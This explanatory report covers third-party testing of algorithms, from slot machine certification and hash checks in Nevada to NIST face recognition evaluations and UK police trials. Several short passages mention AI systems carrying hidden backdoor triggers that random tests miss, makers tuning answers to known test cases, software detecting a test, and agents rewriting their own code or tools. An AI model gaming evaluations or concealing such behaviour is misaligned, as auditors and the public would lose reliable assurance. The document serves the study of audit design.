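# Third-party testing of algorithms, including systems that change after the test

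## What a third-party test is and why change undermines it

In third-party testing of algorithms, an evaluator independent of a program's maker and users checks whether the program meets a requirement stated in advance. Such testing is routine for slot machines and medical devices, and newer for hiring software and large AI models. The word "algorithm" has a broad meaning in this field. In *Auditing algorithms* (2022), the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum apply it to any system that processes data automatically, from simple statistical models to machine learning, where a program derives its behaviour from data.

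A test result describes the version that the evaluator examined. Developers then update, retrain and replace their software, sometimes daily, and some programs change themselves while people use them. How well the result applies to a later version depends on what the test established.

### Tests, audits and third parties

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. A *test* determines one or more characteristics of an object by following a set procedure. An *audit* is broader, because the auditor gathers information about the object and judges how far it meets requirements that must be specified before the audit begins. *Conformity assessment* covers any demonstration that such requirements are met, though laws often use the term more narrowly for the procedure a product must pass before anyone may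 sell or use it.

The requirement is called the *criterion*. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), a usable criterion lets the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence they can obtain. "The system lets through at most 1% of customers under 18" meets that condition, but "The system is accurate" does not.

ISO/IEC classify assessments by who carries them out. A first-party assessment is done by the organisation that provides the object being assessed, a second-party assessment by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser, and a third-party assessment by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A consultant who works under the provider's direction still performs a first-party assessment, because the category depends on who controls the work.

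Definitions of "third-party" differ. ISO/IEC list regulators among the bodies with a user's interest, whereas *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) counts the US Food and Drug Administration's review of a medical AI tool as a third-party audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reserves the term for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire. The looser definition, which requires only independence from maker and user, is more practical, provided that the effect of payment is still treated as an open question. Raji and colleagues warn that if the audited company chooses and pays the auditor and sets the scope, the result may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a first-party audit.

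### The steps of a standardised test

The UK regulators use the example of a supermarket whose cameras estimate whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol. A standardised test of such a system would run as follows.

1. The tester fixes the criterion: of customers under 18, the system may let through at most 1%.
2. The tester identifies the version, with its settings. A *hash* helps here. It is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if any part of the file changes. One fixed, identifiable version is a *snapshot*.
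3. The tester draws test cases from the population that the system will meet in use.
4. The tester runs the cases under controlled conditions and records every output.
5. The tester applies a decision rule chosen beforehand, such as "no failures in 300 cases".
6. The tester reports the result together with the version, the method and the limits of both.
7. Someone decides when to repeat the test, by setting a date or a *re-test trigger*, an event such as a model update that obliges someone to test again.

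The second step is easy to underrate. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition product on members of Congress and got 28 false matches to mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had ignored the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the product's default threshold of 80%. The two sides were judging the same software at different settings.

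### Why every test is a sample

A tester can know a system's output in all circumstances only by trying every possible input, which, as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum notes, is impossible for a system in real use. Testers therefore try a sample of inputs, and even a sample with no failures supports only limited statistical conclusions about the system.

Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent. The chance that *n* cases produce no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who were reporting operations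 without complications. With 300 cases and no failures, the bound is about 1%. A tester needs about 30,000 cases without a failure to lower it to one in 10,000.

The supermarket system would thus just meet its criterion with 300 cases and no failures. But this rule would also reject many good systems. One with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, would still show at least one failure in about a quarter of such tests. A more lenient rule would shift risk to the public by passing more systems that don't meet the requirement. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting presumption determines who has the burden of proof. At the usual 5% level, a maker who must prove a failure rate below 1% needs zero failures in 300 cases, while a regulator who must prove a rate above 1% needs at least seven. If there are one to six failures, neither can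 prove their case, and the starting presumption decides the result.

The arithmetic also holds only if the cases are independent and representative. Ten photographs each of 30 teenagers do not make 300 independent cases, since a system that misjudges a face once will probably misjudge it again. A random sample provides little evidence about failures that someone can provoke on purpose. If a hidden trigger occurs in one input per million, 300 random cases have a 0.03% chance of including it, while an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time.

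### What the tester may see

Evaluators can partly make up for the limits of sampling by examining more than outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) classify access by how far it reaches into the system, with a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how the maker developed and deployed the system.

| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude |
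|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | How this version behaves on the cases tried; seldom why |
| Internal (grey-box or white-box) | Some or all of the model's weights and intermediate values, and at the fullest level the right to train it further | Whether stronger attacks break it, and whether further training brings out dormant capabilities |
| Organisational (outside-the-box) | Documentation, code, training data, the maker's own test results; in some audits also staff interviews and governance records | Where a fault came from and whether the maker's account holds up; by itself, little about exact behaviour |

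Facebook's news feed shows what auditors can gain from organisational access. Cen and Alur recount that, around 2017, one formula for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists later found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. The public learned of it only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor with access to the formula could have asked about the weighting much earlier.

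Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum a tester needs, because it yields evidence about the specific model that people will use. Training data and training methods do not, since the same data and method can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. They compare a black-box tester to someone who may crash-test a car, and a tester with access to the weights to someone who may also inspect each component. A tester can also rerun a black-box test on the next version of the software, even if the maker has rebuilt the inside. Casper and colleagues point out that such tests are unreliable at finding backdoors and other failures that ordinary test sets miss, and that a maker who knows the test cases can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A reusable test therefore needs cases that the maker has not seen.

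Evaluators' access also depends on how much time they get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues propose matching access to the size of the change, with black-box access for a minor update and white-box access for a step-change in capability. They also want evaluators to keep access to a version after its successor is released, because otherwise nobody can replicate the original result.

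### From standard to certificate

Most people who rely on a test see only a certificate, whose value depends on the work of several bodies. A standards body or a legislature writes the requirement. A testing organisation assesses the product against it, and a certification body, often the same organisation, issues a statement that the product conforms. An accreditation body gives these organisations *accreditation*, which is formal recognition that they are competent, impartial and consistent.

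Accreditation bodies check one another through peer evaluation against a common standard, ISO/IEC 17011, according to ILAC, for years the international association of laboratory accreditors. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) says on its page *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* that the new body of that name took over the roles of ILAC and its sister organisation for certification on 1 January 2026.

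Much of the chain is missing for algorithms. The UK regulators found in 2022 that, outside highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation, auditors could enter the market without any assurance of their quality. They also said that an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but no assurance. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) still called for an accreditation programme for auditors of the most advanced AI developers.

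Accreditation does not remove an auditor's financial incentive to favour the party that pays. Raji and colleagues found accreditation in every scheme they surveyed where the audited party chooses and pays the auditor, which suggests that regulators see this danger. They also cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool rather than by the firms they inspected.

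A certificate remains in force after the test, and the standard vocabulary covers this period. *Surveillance* means repeating assessment activities to keep a certificate valid, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw the certificate when the product no longer conforms. These measures work only if the issuing body finds out that something has changed.

### Four kinds of change

The 1% bound from 300 clean cases applies only to one version of the model and one population. A replacement model has its own failure rate, and the tester has no observations of it. Using the same training method does not help much, because retraining can still produce a different model. Engineering knowledge may make a large deterioration unlikely, but that is a separate argument that needs its own evidence. Four kinds of change raise this problem in different ways.

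*Conditions of use can change even if the algorithm does not.* Suppose the age-checking system fails on 0.1% of well-lit young faces and 10% of dimly lit ones. If dim light accounts for 1% of cases, the overall failure rate is 0.2%, and the system has a better than even chance of passing the test with no failures. If it is then installed in late-night shops where dim light accounts for 30% of cases, the rate rises to about 3%. The hash still matches because the files are identical, so only monitoring in use or a test on the new population will reveal the problem.

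*The maker releases a new version.* A *locked model*, one whose parameters stay fixed in use, changes only in this way. In this case, anyone who can compute a hash of the installed files can detect the change. Customers who reach a model over the internet usually cannot do this, so suppliers can make *silent updates*, changes in behaviour that they do not publicly tie to a named version and date. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum notes that some makers retrain their models weekly or even daily, and that earlier performance figures may not hold afterwards. Testing from scratch each time would be slow and expensive, so some regulators approve a plan of future changes in advance.

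*The system learns from use.* Some models retrain on a user's own device with local data, so a thousand users end up with a thousand different models, and no single version represents them all. A tester can still examine the starting version, the learning procedure and any limits on it, but must then argue that every model the procedure produces will meet the criterion.

*The system edits its own code, memory or tools.* An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, may write notes that steer its later behaviour or add a tool that nobody tested, even if its underlying model is locked. In ordinary learning from use, the maker fixes the rule by which the parameters change, but an agent that can rewrite its own code may alter that rule too. A hash of the whole system will then change constantly, so a mismatch with the tested version's hash will no longer show whether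 a change was permitted or dangerous.

These changes often happen together. Brundage and colleagues write that an accurate audit conclusion about an advanced AI system may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding expire automatically when a key condition fails.

### How algorithm auditing began

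Algorithm auditing grew out of studies of racial discrimination as well as product certification. Vecchione and colleagues trace these studies to the United States of the 1940s and 1950s, when civic groups and researchers surveyed race relations in their own communities. In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large audits in which people went through the process of seeking a home, to test whether sellers and landlords treated Black and white applicants differently. Researchers later turned to letters and résumés, which they could match more exactly than people. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered over 1,300 job advertisements with systematically varied résumés, and those signalling a Black applicant drew fewer callbacks.

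In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying this method to internet platforms. They opened with SABRE, American Airlines' flight-booking system, which favoured the airline's own flights in its listings. The airline's president told Congress that this preference was the reason for building the system, and in 1984 US regulators required booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms, because harmful behaviour may appear only when the code meets particular data. They described five designs: reading the code, surveying users, sending automated queries, impersonating users with software ("sock puppets"), and recruiting many people as testers. They preferred the last, partly because the automated methods could violate US anti-hacking law.

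Such studies usually begin after release, when a system may already have harmed people, and the researchers often see only its outputs. For those reasons Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed an internal audit for companies to run before launch, with full access and a documented trail that outsiders could later use. But internal auditors are less independent of the company. The 2022 study *Outsider Oversight*, also led by Raji, reported that Google had dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked publication of critiques of large language models.

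That later study compared audit systems in fields ranging from nursing homes to children's toys. It looked at their scope, the auditor's independence, access and qualifications, and what happens after the audit. The first three of the questions below, which apply to any testing regime for algorithms, are based on those features. The other two matter especially for software, because its maker can replace it overnight and keep the same name.

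1. What is the requirement?
2. Who tests, and who pays?
3. What may the tester see?
4. How does anyone know that the system in use is the one the tester examined?
5. What triggers a new test?

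## Slot machines and the check that installed code matches tested code

A modern slot machine is a computer whose program draws random numbers, converts them into symbols and pays according to a table of prizes. Players cannot see the odds, and a small change to the program could cheat them without any visible sign. Gambling regulators, including Nevada's, therefore want an outside laboratory to examine the program, and they want proof that the machines on the casino floor still run it.

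### What the maker hands over

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) requires a machine's theoretical payout to be at least 75% of the money staked on each wager it offers, and the maker must be able to demonstrate the percentage mathematically.

A slot machine with three reels of 20 equally likely stops has 8,000 combinations. On a one-credit bet, one combination might pay 1,000 credits, 50 combinations 50 credits each, and 700 combinations 5 credits each. If every combination came up once, the machine would take in 8,000 credits and return 1,000 + 2,500 + 3,500 = 7,000, so its theoretical payback is 87.5%.

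A tester who has the reel layouts and the prize table can calculate the machine's payback exactly. Estimating it by playing would take about 5.5 million games to get within one percentage point at 95% confidence, because so much of the return comes from one rare prize.

Laboratories therefore ask for more than a working machine. In *Submit New Software*, Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a private testing company, asks for the complete source code, payback calculations, reel layouts and prize tables. It also asks for instructions for changing the values in memory that hold winning combinations, so that a tester can set up a jackpot and check whether the machine pays it correctly.

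GLI writes standards as well as testing against them. It reports that many jurisdictions use its standards as a starting point for their own rules. Version 3.0 of GLI-11, its standard for gaming devices, is still current ten years after its release. The Maine Gambling Control Board's *Slot Machine and Electronic Table Game Standards* (2021) made that version binding on every slot machine shipped to the state, so a private company that earns its fees from testing wrote part of Maine's law. Nevada publishes its own technical standards.

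### What the laboratory tests

The random number generator needs a separate test, because the payback calculation is correct only if every stop is as likely as the maker claims. For some submissions, GLI asks for a tool that collects the generator's raw output before the program scales or shuffles it. The tester can then examine the generator separately from the code that turns its numbers into cards or symbols.

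The Nevada Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require the random selection process to pass a chi-squared test at the 95% level. The tester counts how often each result occurs (*O*), works out how often it should occur (*E*), and adds up (*O* − *E*)²/*E* over all the results. With ten equally likely stops and 10,000 draws, each stop should come up about 1,000 times, and the total should stay below 16.9. If one stop comes up 1,100 times and the others share the rest evenly, the total is about 11 and the generator passes. If that stop comes up 1,130 times, the total is about 19 and the generator fails. A fair generator also fails one such test in 20, which is probably why the Board requires machines with hardware generators to stop only after two failures in a row.

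The laboratory must also check that the source code it has read produces the program that the machine runs. Otherwise a maker could submit source code that follows the rules and ship a different program. The Board requires the laboratory to attest that the source code, once built, produced software materially identical to the production version it tested. The laboratory signs its results under penalty of perjury and lists the version numbers, the configuration, any departure from the standard tests and any change the maker failed to mention.

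The maker pays for all this and negotiates the fee directly with the laboratory, which Raji and colleagues consider a threat to independence. Nevada allows this arrangement but restricts the laboratory. The laboratory must be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. It may not hold a financial interest in any maker or casino, or help design a game. The Board approves its test methods in advance and can enter its premises at any time.

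The Board then does its own review of the submission, charging the maker $200 an hour for a new machine, according to its *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026). It may also order a trial of up to 180 days in a casino, during which the maker may not change the machine without permission. Before approval, the Board's staff write an explanation of how the machine works, and the maker must correct it or certify it as accurate, again under penalty of perjury. If the machine later behaves differently from that explanation, the Board has grounds to revoke the approval.

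### Comparing the installed files with the approved ones

The laboratory's results include a hash of each relevant file as it will appear after installation. Nevada uses an algorithm called SHA-1, which turns a file of any length into 160 bits, usually written as 40 characters. A change to one letter of a text file gives a completely different result:

| Contents of the file | SHA-1 hash |
|---|---|
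| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | 2fd4e1c67a2d28fced849ee1bb76e7391b93eb12 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cog | de9f2c7fd25e1b3afad3e85a0bd17d9b100db4b3 |

An inspector can compute the hash of an installed file and compare it with the hash of the approved file, without reading any code or playing any games. If the two match, the laboratory's findings apply to this machine as well.

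A mismatch is less informative. In the example machine, a programmer who lowered the 5-credit prize to 3 would change one character and cut the payback to 70%, which is illegal. Lowering it to 4 would give 78.75%, which is legal. Either edit would change the hash completely, and so would a spelling correction on a help screen. The inspector learns that the file is different but cannot tell from the hash whether the machine still complies.

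Slot machines in Nevada check that their installed code matches the tested code whenever they power up, reset or detect an open door. If it doesn't match, the machine can't be played until the operator intervenes. Nevada machines must also support checks on demand. In Missouri, section 45-5.192 of the Code of State Regulations requires such a check to take no more than 20 minutes and to work without restarting the machine.

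Both states also require HMAC, a method that mixes a key into the hash calculation. If the inspector picks a new key each time, an altered machine cannot return a stored copy of the correct hash. It could still calculate the correct hash from a hidden copy of the approved files, so it is safer to have separate equipment read the files directly. The Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario's *Self-Authentication of Gaming Software on the Server* requires that an independent device or program be able to check the critical software on slot machine servers.

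Since 2017 cryptographers have been able to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest maker could in principle submit one and install the other. Nobody has yet found a practical way to create a file that matches the hash of a file someone else wrote. Missouri's gaming commission has committed to continually re-evaluating its hashing methods.

### Changes and remote updates

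Makers need the Board's approval before they modify a machine. The Board's definition of a modification includes any change to a "control program", which covers random number generation, payment of wins, accounting and the software that performs the hash checks. Artwork and sound are exempt unless players need them to understand the game. If a modification is large enough, the Board's chair can treat the result as a new machine.

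Sometimes a component needs a new test even though its code is the same and its hash still matches. Version 1.2 of GLI's *Composite Submission Requirements* (2018), which GLI has since replaced, required makers to resubmit a certified random number generator if they moved it to a different microprocessor or used it to produce numbers outside the range already tested.

The Board offers four routes for changes. Two of them belong to a scheme called ACES, which is open only to online gambling systems.

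| Route | Changes covered | Needed before release | Laboratory certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any modification | The Board's approval | Before submission |
| ACES category 1 | Changes to regulated files with no regulatory effect, such as database tuning | Notice to the Board | Within 180 days |
| ACES category 2 | Minor changes to regulated functions, with no new functions and no effect on revenue reports | The Board's approval | Within 180 days |
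| Emergency | Fixes for cheating or malfunction only | The chair's approval | Sent to a laboratory within 15 days |

In category 1, the maker judges that its own change has no regulatory effect and can release it as soon as it sends the notice. The notice includes the new hashes, so the Board knows which files are in use, but they may go up to six months without being tested by an independent laboratory. The Board accepts this delay in testing in return for faster updates.

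Remote updates go through a central server in the casino. The Board requires the server to verify each file before sending it, and the machine to verify it again before using it. Normally, the machine must be idle for 30 seconds, with no credits on it, before its active software can change. The server checks its own control programs at least once a day and logs every change with the date, the reason and the person responsible. Full administrative access requires at least two people.

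### Ronald Harris and the inspectors' laptops

Ronald Harris was a computer programmer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board in the early 1990s. He was one of five people who reviewed electronic games there, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Former Control Board worker, 'Fixer' and a woman are in 'Black Book'*. The Board's agents carried laptops into casinos to check that slot machines were working correctly. Harris secretly wrote a cheating program for those laptops, as the Las Vegas Sun reported in *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*. When an unsuspecting agent connected a laptop to a slot machine, the program copied itself onto the machine, which would then pay a jackpot to anyone who bet a particular sequence of coins.

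By late 1994 Harris had a second method, which left the machines untouched. Makers had to give regulators their source code for verification. New Jersey police said Harris used a keno game's code and a duplicate of its processing chip to predict which numbers were likely to come up. He and an accomplice won $10,000 from a keno machine in Las Vegas in less than five minutes. In January 1995 they hit a $100,000 prize in Atlantic City, where casino staff grew suspicious because the accomplice wanted cash and had no identification. Harris pleaded guilty in Nevada to four counts of cheating, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea*, and a judge there sentenced him to seven years in prison. Prosecutors had traced at least $42,000 in illegal jackpots.

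The laptop scheme shows that inspection tools need the same scrutiny as the machines. Someone other than the tool's programmer should review it and check its hash before each use, and its connection to the machine should be read-only. A hash check run from Harris's laptops would have been unreliable, because the same program could have falsified the result.

No check of installed files would have exposed the keno scheme, because nobody had altered the game. A chi-squared test would not have helped either, because it measures only whether results are evenly spread, and an evenly spread sequence can still be predictable to someone who knows how the program generates it. The defence is a generator that remains unpredictable even to people who have read its source code. From 1 January 2027, more than 30 years after Harris's arrest, Nevada will approve a machine with a software generator only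 if the generator meets this standard.

Testers with access to source code also need supervision. The Review-Journal reports that the Board changed its internal controls after the case. *Regulation 14* now requires private laboratories to run background checks, have colleagues review each other's work, and wait a year before letting new employees certify products they worked on for a maker or casino. Peer review seems the most relevant of these to a case like Harris's, since a background check cannot detect someone who turns dishonest after being hired.

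### What carries over to machine learning

A hash can identify the weights (the numbers that training produced) of a locked model as easily as it can identify a slot machine's program. The hash must also cover the surrounding code and any settings or standing instructions that affect the output. If the supplier keeps the model on its own servers, the inspector needs either access to the files there or a cryptographic proof of which model is running.

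A match between installed and tested code gives less assurance for a face recognition model than for a slot machine. The laboratory has calculated the slot machine's payback percentage exactly, so a match shows that the installed program has that percentage. Nobody can calculate a face recognition model's error rate from its weights in the same way, so a match shows only that the installed model is the one whose error rate was estimated from a sample of cases.

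Frequent retraining would also strain the system, because every retrained model has a new hash. The Board charges at least $1,800 to review each modified component. At that rate, a maker that retrained one model every week would owe the Board about $94,000 a year, before paying the laboratory.

If a system learns while in use, its weights are supposed to change, so an inspector would have to monitor its behaviour instead. Nevada already monitors games of skill in a similar way, where the payback depends partly on the players. The Board requires these machines to compare actual with theoretical payback every 10,000 games and to stop after three consecutive differences of more than four percentage points.

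Such monitoring works only if the measure is stable enough. The example machine, with its rare jackpot, would fall outside the four-point band in about three of every four checks by chance alone, so it would have a roughly 40% chance of stopping after its first three checks. A game with small, frequent prizes would produce far fewer false alarms.

Neither *Regulation 14* nor the main technical standard for gaming devices mentions AI or machine learning, but their general provisions restrict adaptive games. A machine may not alter any function based on the percentage of stakes it has actually kept. Ontario also prohibits this, and AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs* adds that neither the size of a bet nor the history of play may influence the random source. A machine that learned to lower the odds of winning after a run of large wins would break these rules.

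Nevada allows software to choose which games to offer a player based on objective facts, such as how often the player visits, as long as the software logs each use and the reason. A learning system could make that choice. But the Board also requires prior approval for any change that affects how such supporting equipment operates. Read literally, that requirement could apply to every retraining.

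A system whose learning affected payouts would be harder to approve, because the maker would have to show that payback was at least 75% in every state the system could reach. The maker could solve this by letting the system choose only among prize tables that a laboratory has already tested. The tables' hashes would stay the same, and payback would meet the minimum whichever table the system chose.

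## Face recognition and the hidden test shared by all vendors

A face recognition program compares two photographs and produces a *similarity score*, a number that expresses how alike the faces are. Testers estimate the program's error rate by running it on photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run an ongoing test of this kind since 2017, first called the Face Recognition Vendor Test and now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the submission procedures did not change with the name.

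The evaluation has two main tracks. In *verification*, or 1:1 matching, the program checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. In *identification*, or 1:N searching, it searches a database of N people for one person.

### How NIST runs the test

Developers write their software to fit an interface that NIST specifies, so NIST can feed photographs to every program in the same way and get scores back in the same form. The interface document, *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023), also sets time limits, which prevent a developer from winning with software too slow to use.

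The developer then sends a compiled library, which NIST (2020) treats as a black box. Unlike slot machine makers, the developers don't pay for the test, according to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*. They may submit whenever they are ready, but no more than once every 120 days, according to Identity Week's launch report, *NIST to hold new round of face recognition algorithm evaluation*.

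NIST runs each library on photographs that US government agencies have collected, such as mugshots and visa photos. The developers never see these images. The comparisons should come in random order, so that a program cannot use the order to predict whether a pair matches. This is a modest precaution against software that detects a test. NIST publishes the results under the developers' names.

The scores are comparable because every program uses the same interface and processes the same photographs. A company that tests its own product can choose easy photographs. Secrecy keeps developers from training on the test images, though published scores still reveal a little about them. A developer who submitted a new variant every day and kept the best would gradually fit the software to the hidden images, and the 120-day limit makes that much slower.

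### The threshold and two kinds of error

The system reports a match if the score reaches a *threshold*. The system's owner chooses the threshold, which determines how often each kind of error occurs.

- The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. If 10 of a million such pairs do, the rate is 0.00001.
- The *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that fall below it. If 20 of 1,000 such pairs do, the rate is 2%.

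Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches, so neither rate means much without the other.

Developers also use different scales for their scores. Slides by NIST's Grother show the scores four programs gave to two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 program from Paravision gave them 0.4118, a strong match on its scale, while a 2014 program from NEC gave them 0.562, which is not a match on its scale. NIST therefore sets a separate threshold for each program so that all have the same overall false match rate, and then compares their false non-match rates.

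Measuring such rare errors takes an enormous number of comparisons. In one experiment, NIST compared 442,019 photographs with 441,517 others, producing 195 billion pairs. Each photograph appears in hundreds of thousands of pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the rule of three may overstate how well they can reveal extremely low error rates.

### Why a search multiplies false matches

The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police forces run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test described below. Suppose a program's false match rate is one in a million, the level NIST uses by default for its verification rankings, as Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports. If a search consists of 19 million separate comparisons, the expected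 number of false matches is

19,000,000 × 0.000001 = 19 per search,

or 475,000 a month. At a false match rate of 0.00003, which NIST uses in its demographic tables, each search would produce 570. For a 99% chance of no false match at all, the rate would have to be about one in 1.9 billion.

This arithmetic does not work for every product. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that some identification programs do more than repeat a 1:1 comparison N times, so testers have to measure their errors in real searches. The usual measure is the *false positive identification rate*, the share of searches for someone not in the database that return at least one match. Its counterpart, the *true positive identification rate*, is the share of searches for someone in the database that find the right person.

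Some investigators set no threshold and ask for, say, the 50 most similar faces. Every search for a person who is not in the database then returns 50 wrong people, and the outcome depends on whoever reviews the list.

### The 2019 study of demographic groups

Most systems apply one threshold to everyone, so if a program tends to give higher scores to pairs of different people from one group, that group will have more false matches. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) measured this effect in 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from US mugshots, immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings.

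False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. With the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. They were also two to five times as common for women as for men, and more common for children and the elderly. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data affects these rates, though the study did not investigate causes.

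The differences were avoidable, since some developers submitted identification algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives. One of these algorithms, from NEC, was by many measures the most accurate NIST had tested.

The study also showed that the number of false matches depends on how people are paired. Testers had often paired people at random, which mostly produces pairs who differ in sex, age or ethnicity. Pairs of the same sex, age group and country of birth produce far more false matches, and they better represent an impostor who chooses a plausible identity to steal.

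Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had formally specified how large a demographic difference is tolerable in any use of biometrics. NIST measures and ranks algorithms but lets buyers decide what is good enough. Its current tables give the ratio of the worst group's false match rate to the best group's, which is similar to the impact ratios in New York City's hiring audits.

### Results and rules in 2026

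By March 2026 the verification track listed more than 350 algorithms. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the September results brought new leaders but that the demographic disparities persisted. In the identification track, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reported that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose high in the rankings soon after its first verification results. This is possible because the test is hidden, which makes an unknown company's result as credible as an established one's.

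In August, Singal (2026) found in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between vendors are narrowing. A difference of a few places in the ranking is therefore less useful than it used to be for choosing a product. Vendors still advertise their rankings, and in the same month Idemia announced that it was first in most of the identification scenarios, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026).

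In October NIST changed the entry rule for the identification track. New participants must now first meet a minimum accuracy standard in verification, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026). Since 2019 NIST had asked for "high accuracy" in verification (NIST, 2019). The new threshold governs entry to a test, and passing it does not certify a product for any particular use.

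### From the ranking to the product in use

NIST tests prototypes from research laboratories, and Grother and colleagues caution that these may not have been available as finished products. NIST's tables identify an algorithm by name and submission date, not by hash, so a police force cannot use them to check whether the product it bought contains the code NIST tested.

The test photographs may also differ from those used in practice. The 2019 study used no surveillance video and no images from the internet, whereas British police search with stills from CCTV, doorbell cameras and social media. A new version has no result until the developer submits it. No rule requires developers to submit one or customers to install the version that scored well. Grother and colleagues advise owners to measure how well the algorithm they actually use performs on their own images, perhaps with the help of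 a testing laboratory.

In 2022, London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test their NEC face recognition software. They already knew from NIST's results that the software used a high-performing algorithm, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), but they wanted to know how it performed on the street.

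*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the test, in which volunteers walked through the crowds at five live police deployments in London and Cardiff. NPL later replayed the video through the system, using a *watchlist* (a set of photographs of people to look for) that included the volunteers. With a watchlist of 10,000 and the software's default threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of volunteers who were on the list and raised a false alert for about one in 6,000 people who were not on it. At lower thresholds, Black volunteers had significantly more false alerts than white or Asian volunteers.

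The trial also found that the system recognised only 83% of volunteers under 20, compared with 90% of older ones, partly because taller people in the crowd hid the younger volunteers from the camera. Tests on portrait photographs could not have revealed this problem.

In use, the system has raised fewer false alerts than the trial suggested. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, or about one in 330,000. Mansfield's estimate was imprecise because it was based on false matches for seven volunteers. But police records cannot replace the trial, because they don't show how many wanted people walked past without an alert.

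### A near-perfect score and a biased system

The software behind the Police National Database did much worse. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the version in use, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, with photographs of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody images. Without a threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, and a ranking on that measure would have shown almost no difference between groups. Searches for people who were not in the database gave a different picture:

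| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, which in this table means a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. A false match may make someone in the database a suspect. The Home Office points out that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both review every match, but NPL did not test how well they do so.

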